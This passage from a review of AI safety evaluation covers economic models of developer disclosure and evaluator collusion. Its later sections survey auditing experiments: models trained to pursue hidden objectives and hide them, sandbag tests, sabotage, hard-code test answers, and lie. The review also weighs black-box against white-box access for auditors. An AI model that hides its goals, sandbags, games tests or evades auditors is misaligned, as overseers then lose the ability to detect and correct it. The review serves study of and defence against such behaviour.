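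The same logic should apply to a government that occasionally commissions a deep re-examination of an evaluator's work. Realistically, the government would pay the evaluator normally and take money back if the re-examination showed that the evaluator missed something it should have caught, which resembles the vigilant incentive. The evaluator could lose only a limited payment, so re-examinations could not be extremely rare. They would also need at least as much access as the original evaluation, because a second team with black-box access could not know what the first team should have found in the developer's files.

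### The missing model

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no formal model in which an evaluator pays to learn a developer's private knowledge. The closest models are about other hired agents. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an AI service that privately chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a human annotator who judges AI outputs for a company and may do so carelessly. Both papers deal with hidden effort, but neither includes a third party who holds the facts that the agent is supposed to discover.

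The search was limited and may have missed older or differently worded work. Still, the absence is a weakness, because in all the calculations above the evaluator's access is a given number, such as the 30% of dangers it can catch. In practice the developer has a lot of control over that number, because it can answer a question fully or narrowly and can decide not to run a test whose result it would have to share.

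## Economic models of what a developer learns and reveals

A developer can leave an evaluator uninformed by hiding what it knows or by never finding out. Economists have studied both choices, mostly in sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. A developer is in a similar position when it wants customers and governments to believe that its system is safe.

### Why silence can give a seller away

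*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explained why sellers might reveal almost everything even if no law required it. Suppose AI systems have safety scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally common, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet, but can't publish a false one, because customers can check.

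If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would do better to publish. Customers would then realise that the silent developers all scored below 50, and would expect 25 from them. Developers between 25 and 50 would then want to publish too, which would lower the expected score of the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers assume that any developer who stays silent has the worst score.

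AI Lab Watch reasoned roughly this way when it gave Google a poor rating on security for disclosing little. The rating was fair only if a company with good security would have said so, and economists have found several reasons why a seller with good news might keep quiet.

### What lets a developer keep quiet

Publishing may cost something. If it costs 10, a developer gains from publishing only if its score, minus 10, is higher than what customers expect from silent developers. When everyone below a cut-off $t$ keeps quiet, customers expect $t/2$ from them, so the cut-off satisfies

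$$t - 10 = t/2,$$

which gives $t = 20$. Unravelling stops early, but silence is still bad news, because it comes only from developers that score below 20. If publishing cost 50 or more, nobody would do it, and silence would tell customers nothing.

Ronald Dye (1985) pointed out that a silent seller may have nothing to disclose. Suppose a quarter of developers haven't tested their systems, and customers can't tell which ones. Developers that have tested then keep quiet if they score below 33.3. Half of the silent group are untested developers, with an average score of 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average 16.7. Customers therefore expect a score of 33.3 from any silent developer, so nobody with a lower score wants to publish. In general, if a share $p$ of developers is untested, the cut-off is $100\sqrt{p}/(1+\sqrt{p})$. Even if only 1% are untested, developers with the worst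 9% of scores can hide among them.

Trade secrets have a similar effect. Some developers have tested their system but can't publish the results without showing competitors how they trained it. If these developers, instead of untested ones, make up a quarter of the total, and are no safer or more dangerous than the rest, the arithmetic is the same. A developer with bad results can then claim to be protecting secrets. An evaluator that reads the results in confidence and publishes only its conclusion would remove this excuse, as long as competitors can't work out the secret from the conclusion.

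A developer's excuse that it hasn't tested is harder to take away, because an evaluator can confirm that a test result is real but usually can't confirm that the developer has no others. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm is ignorant of its product's risks. They think a state might find out what the firm knew, because it can compel testimony under oath. An embedded evaluator with access to internal records could learn more than a private auditor but less than a state.

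Penalties for withholding information can even reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often as the chance of discovery or the damages rise, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to a government wouldn't compensate the buyers, so it shouldn't have this effect.

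### Duties to disclose and deliberate ignorance

If a law required developers to disclose whatever they know, a developer could comply and still have less to disclose by learning less. METR warned in 2025 that disclosure duties could therefore lead developers to avoid finding risks. The economic argument behind this concern is older, and it doesn't always count against a disclosure duty.

Sellers have a lot to gain from testing when they can publish good results and hide bad ones. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that this freedom leads to too much testing, because sellers will pay for a test that only helps them get a better price and doesn't make the product more valuable. A duty to disclose removes that gain. It discourages sellers from testing, but in Shavell's model the tests it discourages weren't worth their cost. Shavell found that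 buyers, by contrast, may need the freedom to keep what they learn to themselves, since otherwise they might have too little reason to look for useful information.

For dangerous products, Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose can do real damage. Let $h$ be the harm that a firm's product is expected to cause, and $\pi(h)$ the firm's profit when customers know $h$. If the firm has to disclose what it learns, a test is worth

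$$E[\pi(h)] - \pi(E[h])$$

to it. This is its average profit when customers learn the truth, minus its profit when they assume an average level of harm. Without the duty, the firm reveals $h$ only if it is below $h_N$, the level that customers expect from a silent firm. The test is then worth

$$\int_0^{h_N} [\pi(h) - \pi(h_N)]\, f(h)\, dh,$$

where $f(h)$ is the probability density of each level of harm. This second amount is always larger. The firm can bury bad results, and if it doesn't test, it suffers from customers' suspicion that it is hiding something.

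Firms test more when they are free to withhold the results. The extra testing can be good for the public, because a firm that has to disclose usually captures only part of the benefit of a test. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it captures exactly half. But firms with that freedom also hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for which effect is larger.

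In their model, the extra tests help customers only when the results are good. This makes it a weak argument for secrecy about AI, where the bad results matter most. But someone who learns of a danger can also fix it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) examines this possibility using the example of a house whose owner suspects water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners have to show buyers any survey they commission, those with the strongest suspicions avoid commissioning one and hope that buyers will assume the house is average. Owners of sound houses, meanwhile, pay for surveys they don't need, to distinguish their houses from the rest. Under a similar rule, a developer that has seen a worrying early sign would have the most reason not to investigate it.

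In the basic version of the model, letting owners keep quiet doesn't help if only the buyer can repair the house, because an owner who finds water never mentions it. It can help if the owner can make the repairs before selling. Developers are in that position, since they can retrain a system before they release it. An evaluator might then never learn that the danger had existed, which matters if the repair only partly worked.

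Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule under which the owner has to disclose only after the sale is final. This rule encourages more testing than an ordinary duty to disclose, but less than no duty. For an AI system, a report after release would come too late for any danger that the release creates.

A right to keep quiet is also of little use if the other side can ask. Bar-Gill and Porat note that a buyer could ask whether the owner has had a survey with bad results. If the law requires a truthful answer, the question has the same effect as a duty to disclose. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on this kind of answer from OpenAI, which stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. A developer can make such a statement more easily if it has run fewer tests.

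### A developer's decision whether to test

Suppose a test costs a developer 10, and its system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the developer finds a danger, it must disclose it and delay the release while engineers fix the problem. The delay costs 100. If the developer releases a dangerous system, investigators trace the harm back to the developer half the time, and it then pays a penalty of 200, whether or not it knew of the danger.

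Testing costs the developer $10 + 0.2 \times 100 = 30$ on average, while not testing costs $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 200 = 20$, so the developer doesn't test. If the test were free, it would be indifferent. Being more worried about its system wouldn't change its decision, because a danger costs it 100 on average whether it knows or not. Testing would still lose it 10 if it thought there was a 90% chance that the system was dangerous.

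If a dangerous release caused more than 150 in harm, the public would want the developer to test. Testing would cost the developer the same as not testing if the government raised the penalty to 300, if investigators could trace three quarters of cases, or if a faster fix halved the cost of the delay. A harsher penalty for knowingly hiding a danger would not help, because a developer that hasn't tested isn't knowingly hiding anything.

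Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure rules make no difference if a firm always pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers don't need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them, and the firm has its own reason to find out what it is likely to owe. In the example, a developer that always paid for the full harm would test whenever the harm exceeded 150, which is what the public would want. This result is hard to apply to AI because a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

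The law could also require the test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not discourage testing if a government could regulate testing perfectly. Actual rules are cruder. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could similarly run a required test with little effort at elicitation and find nothing.

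Adding an outside evaluator that finds 60% of dangers before release does not make the developer test. Ignorance still costs the developer 20, so it can leave the testing to the evaluator at no extra cost. If the evaluator finds a danger, the developer pays 100 for the delay. If the evaluator misses it, the developer faces the usual average penalty of 100.

To change this, the government could charge the developer an extra penalty $L$ for any danger that the evaluator finds first. Ignorance then costs

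$$20 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \times L,$$

which is more than 30 once $L$ is above 83.3. The table gives the developer's average cost in each case, including the case where it tests and then hides what it finds.

| What the developer does | No evaluator | Evaluator finds 60% of dangers | The same, with an extra penalty of 100 for late discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and discloses | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Doesn't test | 20 | 20 | 32 |
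| Tests and hides any danger | 30 | 30 | 42 |

The extra penalty also gives the developer a reason to obstruct the evaluator. If narrower access meant that the evaluator found 40% of dangers instead of 60%, ignorance would cost the developer only 28, and it would go back to not testing. A penalty for late discovery therefore works best alongside a right of access that the developer can't narrow.

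Real developers can't stay entirely ignorant, because they have to measure what their systems can do in order to sell them, and some of those measurements reveal dangers. The example fits best for tests with little commercial use, such as checking whether a system would help someone make a pathogen.

### Menus of contracts and information rents

A government can sometimes learn what a developer knows by offering it a choice of contracts. David Baron and Roger Myerson (1982) worked out the best menu of contracts for regulating a monopoly whose costs the regulator doesn't know. Their reasoning also applies to a government that pays developers to give an evaluator access.

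Suppose half of all developers keep tidy records, and providing full access costs them 10 while limited access costs them 4. The other half keep messy records, so full access costs them 20 and limited access costs them 8. Each developer knows whether its records are tidy, but the government doesn't. If the government offers 20 for full access, every developer accepts, and those with tidy records make a profit of 10.

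The government could instead offer 14 for full access or 8 for limited access. A messy developer would lose 6 by giving full access, so it chooses limited access and breaks even. A tidy developer earns 4 either way, so a slightly higher payment for full access would lead it to choose that. Each developer's choice then reveals the state of its records, and the average payment falls from 20 to 11.

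The tidy developer's profit of 4 is called an information rent. The government can't avoid paying it as long as it offers 8 for limited access, because a tidy developer could pretend to be messy. It can reduce the rent only by buying even less access from messy developers. Baron and Myerson's regulator faces the same compromise, and accepts too little output from high-cost firms in order to pay less to low-cost ones. Providing full access costs a messy developer only 12 more than providing limited access, but the government will still prefer the menu to buying full access from everyone unless full access is worth at least 18 more than limited access.

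Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986) extended the analysis to a regulator who can see a firm's final costs but not how hard the firm tried to keep them down. The best menu of contracts offers the most efficient firms something close to a fixed price, so they keep whatever they save. Less efficient firms choose ones that reimburse more of their costs.

A menu of options could also reveal how safe a developer believes its system is. The government could let developers choose between a thorough examination, which costs them 30, and a quick release with a penalty of 300 if the system proves dangerous. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 2% expects to pay 6 under the quick release, so it chooses that option. A developer that puts the chance at 20% expects to pay 60, so it chooses the examination. Evaluators could then concentrate on the systems that worry their own developers.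 But an overconfident developer would choose the quick release, as would one that knew it could never pay the penalty. A developer that has avoided testing also has little private knowledge to reveal.

### Collusion between evaluator and developer

If an evaluator can discover what a developer is hiding, the evaluator's silence is valuable to the developer. Tirole (1986) modelled this with a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes obtains proof of what the agent knows. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't forge it. The agent will pay the supervisor to hide the proof, up to the amount the agent would lose if it came out. The principal can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor at least that much to hand over the proof.

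This can make an evaluator expensive. In the access example, proof that a developer's records are tidy would save the government 4, because it could offer that developer 10 for full access instead of 14. But the developer would pay the evaluator up to 4 to hide the proof, so the government would have to give the evaluator everything it saved. The evaluator is worth hiring if bribes are harder to pay than rewards. The developer and evaluator may have to disguise a bribe and risk prosecution for it, so a bribe of 4 may be worth only 2 to the evaluator. The government can then buy the proof for slightly more than 2.

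The penalty for late discovery can also encourage collusion. If the evaluator reports a danger, the developer loses 100 from the delay and pays the extra penalty. If the evaluator keeps quiet, the developer loses 100 on average from the danger. A developer that hasn't tested would therefore pay the evaluator up to the amount of the extra penalty to keep quiet. If the penalty is 90, which is enough to make testing worthwhile, it would pay up to 90. A government that raises the penalty may also have to raise the evaluator's reward for reporting, or its punishment for hiding what it finds.

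The prospect of future work, earlier access or a friendlier working relationship may be enough to keep an evaluator quiet, even if the AI developer offers no money and the two sides never discuss a deal. METR has admitted that the need for good relationships affected which redactions it objected to. This shows that an evaluator can feel this kind of pressure, though it isn't evidence of collusion. One defence is to use two evaluators, neither of which knows what the other has found, since the developer would then have to keep both quiet.

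### Models written with AI in mind

Unravelling requires customers to notice that a developer hasn't told them something. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who doesn't know that a useful measurement exists, and so can't be suspicious when nobody mentions it. In the paper's model, a client pays an agent to do a job without knowing what the job will cost the agent. The agent knows of a metric that helps predict the cost. Before seeing the metric's value for a particular job, the agent decides whether to tell the client about the metric, and it can't falsify the value later.

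The agent can gain or lose by revealing a metric, depending on which jobs the metric identifies. Suppose that each job is worth 11 to the client and costs the agent 1, 4, 8 or 9, with equal probability. The client does best to offer 4, and the agent takes only the two cheaper jobs, for an average profit of 0.75. If the agent reveals a metric that identifies the two expensive jobs, the client will offer 9 for those and still offer 4 for the others, and the agent's average profit will rise to 1. But if the agent reveals a metric that identifies the cheapest job, the client will offer only 1 for that job and 4 for the rest, and the agent's average profit will fall to zero.

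Wang and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. Under certain conditions, agents want to reveal metrics that single out their most costly tasks and conceal metrics that single out their least costly ones. An agent may also prefer to reveal a metric with random noise added, which can leave both sides better off than concealing it would. Wang and colleagues mention AI regulation as a motivation, but their data come from Uber and Lyft prices in Boston.

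Applied to AI, the model suggests that a developer will readily tell a government about measurements showing that its safety work is difficult, and keep quiet about those showing that it is easy. The model is less helpful for measurements of danger, because a developer will often have run a test and seen the result before deciding whether to tell anyone that the test exists.

Even an evaluator that knows what to measure can't measure everything equally well, and developers may neglect whatever it measures poorly. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an audit that adds noise to its statistics to protect the people in the data. The developer divides its safety work among several kinds of harm to minimise the cost of the work plus a measure of how much harm the audit exposes. In one example, three harms are equal in size, but one matters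 three times as much to the public as each of the others. If the audit treats all three alike, the developer puts 0.177 units of effort into each. If the audit concentrates on the most important harm, the developer puts 0.375 units into that one and 0.049 into each of the others.

Total harm, weighted by importance, falls from about 4.19 to 3.97, so the neglect is worth accepting in this example. It would not be worth accepting if the auditor had misjudged which harm was important. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly real developers respond in this way.

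An evaluator could instead hide which tests it will use. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) considers a developer that knows of important tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer has no reason to train its system for anything else. If the evaluator draws a test at random from a secret set, the developer has to train for everything it thinks the set might contain. This can include tasks unknown to the evaluator, so the evaluator benefits from the developer's private knowledge without learning it. But this relies on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows, which may become less likely the longer they work together.

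Truong and colleagues put a limit on what the public loses when the developer trains for the tests it expects rather than for what matters. The loss is at most

$$4B \times d,$$

where $d$ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the developer's beliefs about the tests and the true importance of the tasks. $B$ is the largest difference that the choice of system can make to the score on any task. Since the loss can't exceed $B$ anyway, the guarantee is useful only if $d$ is below a quarter.

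Each test that the evaluator reveals also teaches the developer what the secret set contains. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, then after $m$ revealed tests the limit becomes

$$4B\,\frac{m}{m + |F|},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, the guarantee stops being useful after about 133 revealed tests. An evaluator that reveals ten tests in each round gets there in 14 rounds. Revealing one test at a time would give it 133 rounds, but a score based on a single test is very noisy.

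The evaluator can partly escape this trade-off by finding gaps in its own coverage and adding tests to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI systems that had taken MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The simulated evaluator initially knew about four of eight skills. The loss kept growing when the evaluator didn't fill the gaps, but rose and then fell when it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tests and rarely updated them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

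In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) look for contracts that stop an AI provider from secretly using a cheaper model, even when the customer can leave at any time. Paying for each success doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first one, because the provider then gets a single payment whichever model it uses. On a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. If each attempt costs that much, one success costs the provider on average about 44 with Opus and about 16 with Sonnet, so the provider makes more money by using Sonnet.

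The contract that requires the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum if the results are at least as likely to have come from the better model as from the cheaper one. To calculate this, the customer has to know how well both models perform. Velasevic and colleagues also offer an approximate audit that needs only a promised standard $s_0$ and a score $s_t$ for each job. The auditor starts with $E_0 = 1$ and after each job calculates

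$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,[1 + \lambda(s_0 - s_t)],$$

where $\lambda$ is a stake that it chooses before seeing the score. In effect, the auditor bets against the provider, and $E$ is its winnings.

Suppose the provider promises to pass 80% of jobs and the stake is 1. Each pass multiplies $E$ by 0.8, and each failure multiplies it by 1.8. If the provider keeps its promise, the chance that $E$ ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. If it passes only half of the jobs, $E$ will typically reach 20 after about 16 jobs. The customer can therefore refuse to pay when $E$ is above 20, and an honest provider will lose its payment at most 5% of the time, no matter when the customer leaves. The customer still needs some idea of the provider's costs to set a payment large enough to make the better model worthwhile for the provider.

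A safety evaluator could use the same calculation with black-box access and stop at any time. But the calculation can detect only a shortfall in scores that the evaluator already has. If a developer knows of a danger that the tests don't cover, or its system behaves well only because it recognises the tests, $E$ will stay low.

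## Experiments on what different kinds of access let an auditor find

The economic models above take as given the share of dangers that an evaluator can catch. Researchers can measure this share by hiding a fault in an AI model, giving auditors different kinds of access, and counting how often they find the fault. The experiments described here, from 2025 and 2026, bear on an older argument about whether an auditor can do a good job with queries alone.

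### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure with an unusual trigger. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately, for example to see what the model would write without its output filter. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

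With white-box access, an auditor could use gradients to search for inputs that break the model, examine its internal workings, and train it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Some companies had argued for less access, including Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

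Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It provides evidence about the actual system, works for any system design, and carries less risk than deeper access. They also thought that black-box results were certain to match how the system behaves in practice, which is doubtful if a model can recognise when it is being tested. The two papers conflict less than their emphases suggest, because Cen and Alur also asked when an auditor needs more than the minimum.

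### A game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. The training material included artificial documents describing about 50 of these flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations. They then trained the model to conceal its objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it.

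*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that failed could only query the model through an ordinary interface, whereas a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

This is what Casper and colleagues would have predicted, but only one team had black-box access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. The data included documents describing the flaws, so a team could have found important clues by reading them, without looking inside the model.

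Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. In the original study, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the replica. Examining the model's internals was more promising. One feature was active when the model inserted pointless decimals or recommended films, and also when it processed the training documents about the flaws. But the researchers already knew which flaws they had planted and did not run a new auditing game, so they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the flaws.

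Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have turned to automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that solved the original game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

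### AuditBench

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama, each to hide one of 14 behaviours. These included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half the versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. All also learned not to confess, half by a milder method and half by a stronger one that directly penalised confessions.

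The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
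|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without the chat format, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

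The three best tools are all black-box, which counts against the expectation that white-box access finds more on its own. Ordinary customer access still may not be enough, because an auditor needs unusual control over the input to remove the chat format or write the start of a reply, and a developer may not offer it.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from conversations, and slightly reduced success on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An experiment that used only the easiest models would have made white-box auditing look much more effective.

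Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent often failed to use good evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool, the agent never used it. When a model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, a white-box tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about coding. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating these false admissions.

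Tools sometimes helped a lot when the agent could interpret the evidence. In one group of models, agents without extra tools noticed a hidden bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. A white-box tool that breaks activations into recognisable features raised this to eight, but generating opening words for the model's replies raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Having the model write users' messages exposed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 on two versions, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic.

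These success rates probably don't carry over to naturally occurring faults. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, which may make the fault easier to find than one that develops gradually. Training the model not to confess makes the fault harder to find. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since an evaluator who reported ten suspected faults to a developer, at least nine of them wrong, would soon lose credibility.

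### Counting false alarms

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did penalise wrong accusations in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits designed to look suspicious. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models, and classified two correctly. Random guessing would have classified an average of two and a half correctly.

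Being able to train the models still helped in one important way, because training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator could therefore use this training to measure how capable a model is, but would need more evidence to accuse it of sandbagging.

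The auditors had already studied the same models for 160 hours when the second stage began, so comparing the two stages doesn't isolate the effect of access. Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a detection rate, because they had one team of auditors and so few models. Their sandbagging models may also be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag to serve their own goals.

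Auditors do better against models that don't hide what they are doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, so catching them is a minimum standard for an audit and doesn't show that the audit would catch a careful deceiver.

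### Exchanging access for data and computing power

A developer that refuses to show an evaluator its model's internals might still agree to unlimited queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho asked how much of one resource would make up for a lack of another. Cen and Alur had earlier defended black-box access as a minimum, and the new experiments measure what an auditor gains from more access than that.

Goyal and colleagues jointly varied the level of access $\ell$, the number of queries $n$, and the auditor's computing capacity $p$. The auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about a model from the information it receives. Its computing capacity is its number of parameters (adjustable values). At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level gives the probability or score behind the answer, and higher levels give the model's hidden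 layers (its intermediate stages of calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

For every combination of resources, they trained probes and recorded the best performance, $P(\ell,n,p)$. A level curve joins the combinations that perform equally well:

$$P(\ell,n,p)=c.$$

Suppose an auditor with 1,000 queries and no access to hidden layers performs as well as one with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer. Both are on the same level curve, and 900 extra queries can replace access to the layer. If no number of extra queries can bring an auditor up to the curve it could reach with the layer, queries can't replace that access. Another kind of probe might do better with the same resources, so $P$ is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

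Goyal and colleagues applied this method to three tasks. They measured performance on two of them by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
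| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
| Size of probe | 500–200,000 parameters | 500–100,000 parameters | About 1,200–30,000 parameters |
| Benefit of access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less |
| Benefit of queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Little gain beyond about 100 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
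| Benefit of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little gain beyond the smallest probes | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

#### Estimating a fairness gap

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|E[f(x)\mid A=1]-E[f(x)\mid A=0]\right|,$$

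where $f(x)$ is the prediction for a case $x$ and $A$ records the group. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered much more here than the kind of access. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs to see enough of them. If an auditor compared the two groups' averages, with half the queries going to each group and about half the answers in each being positive, the standard error of the difference would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. Seeing the hidden layers would do little to correct for a small, unrepresentative sample.

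However, the query count excludes the data needed to train the probe, which learned from 1,155 other classifiers whose true gaps the researchers had measured. A real auditor would need a similar collection before 100 queries to a new model could be as informative.

#### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes replaced the auditor's input with a similar one and returned the classifier's result for that input. The developer chose replacements that reversed the prediction but left the model's confidence about the same.

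An auditor with access only to predictions did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its probe was. An "approve" or "reject" doesn't reveal which case the model processed, so the auditor would have to know the correct answer in advance. Access to the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. The first layer plausibly helped because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Of the three tasks, this one most clearly supports Casper and colleagues.

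How much access the auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variation, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite prediction as the substitute. The model's confidence on these inputs tended to be very low, so the auditor could catch nearly every substitution from the score alone. In the main experiment, the developer disguised the score but handed over the substitute's hidden layers unaltered. A developer that expected an auditor to examine the hidden layers might choose substitutes that matched those too, or invent the values, which would make the extra access less useful.

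#### Detecting lies

The third task used four large language models and an existing collection of their honest and dishonest replies. A hidden instruction told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then a user asked whether a statement was true. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

With 3,000 labelled replies and no access to hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, the average was higher, at 0.92, even with only 100 replies. With one layer and all 3,000 replies, it reached 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing, so a developer could provide most of the benefit by revealing one layer, which is useful to know when negotiating access.

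How much extra access helped varied between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which access to deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for having no access to hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

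All of these results concern the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on new kinds of lie. In one, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, the model deliberately picked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a third, the model falsely described its own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones.

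More access sometimes made the probes perform worse. On the multiple-choice lies, they did best when given only the reply and a summary of its word probabilities, and did worse when given hidden layers. With 3,000 training replies, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. When probes had access to hidden layers, more training data also tended to make them worse on new lies, mostly beyond about 560 replies. Larger probes helped slightly.

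Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie. On Llama, performance fell least on the false self-descriptions, where the model could also have been told to lie. If this explanation is right, deeper access helped the probes recognise their training examples more than it helped them recognise dishonesty. An evaluator who tested a lie detector only on lies the model was instructed to tell could become confident in a tool that fails on the uninstructed lies evaluators need to catch.

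Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This is sensible advice when the auditor can state the question in advance and has labelled examples. But a thousand more queries can replace access to a hidden layer only if the auditor knows how to use them, so the exchange rates are much less useful for finding an unknown fault, which was the task in the hidden-objective game and AuditBench.

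### Motive and company records

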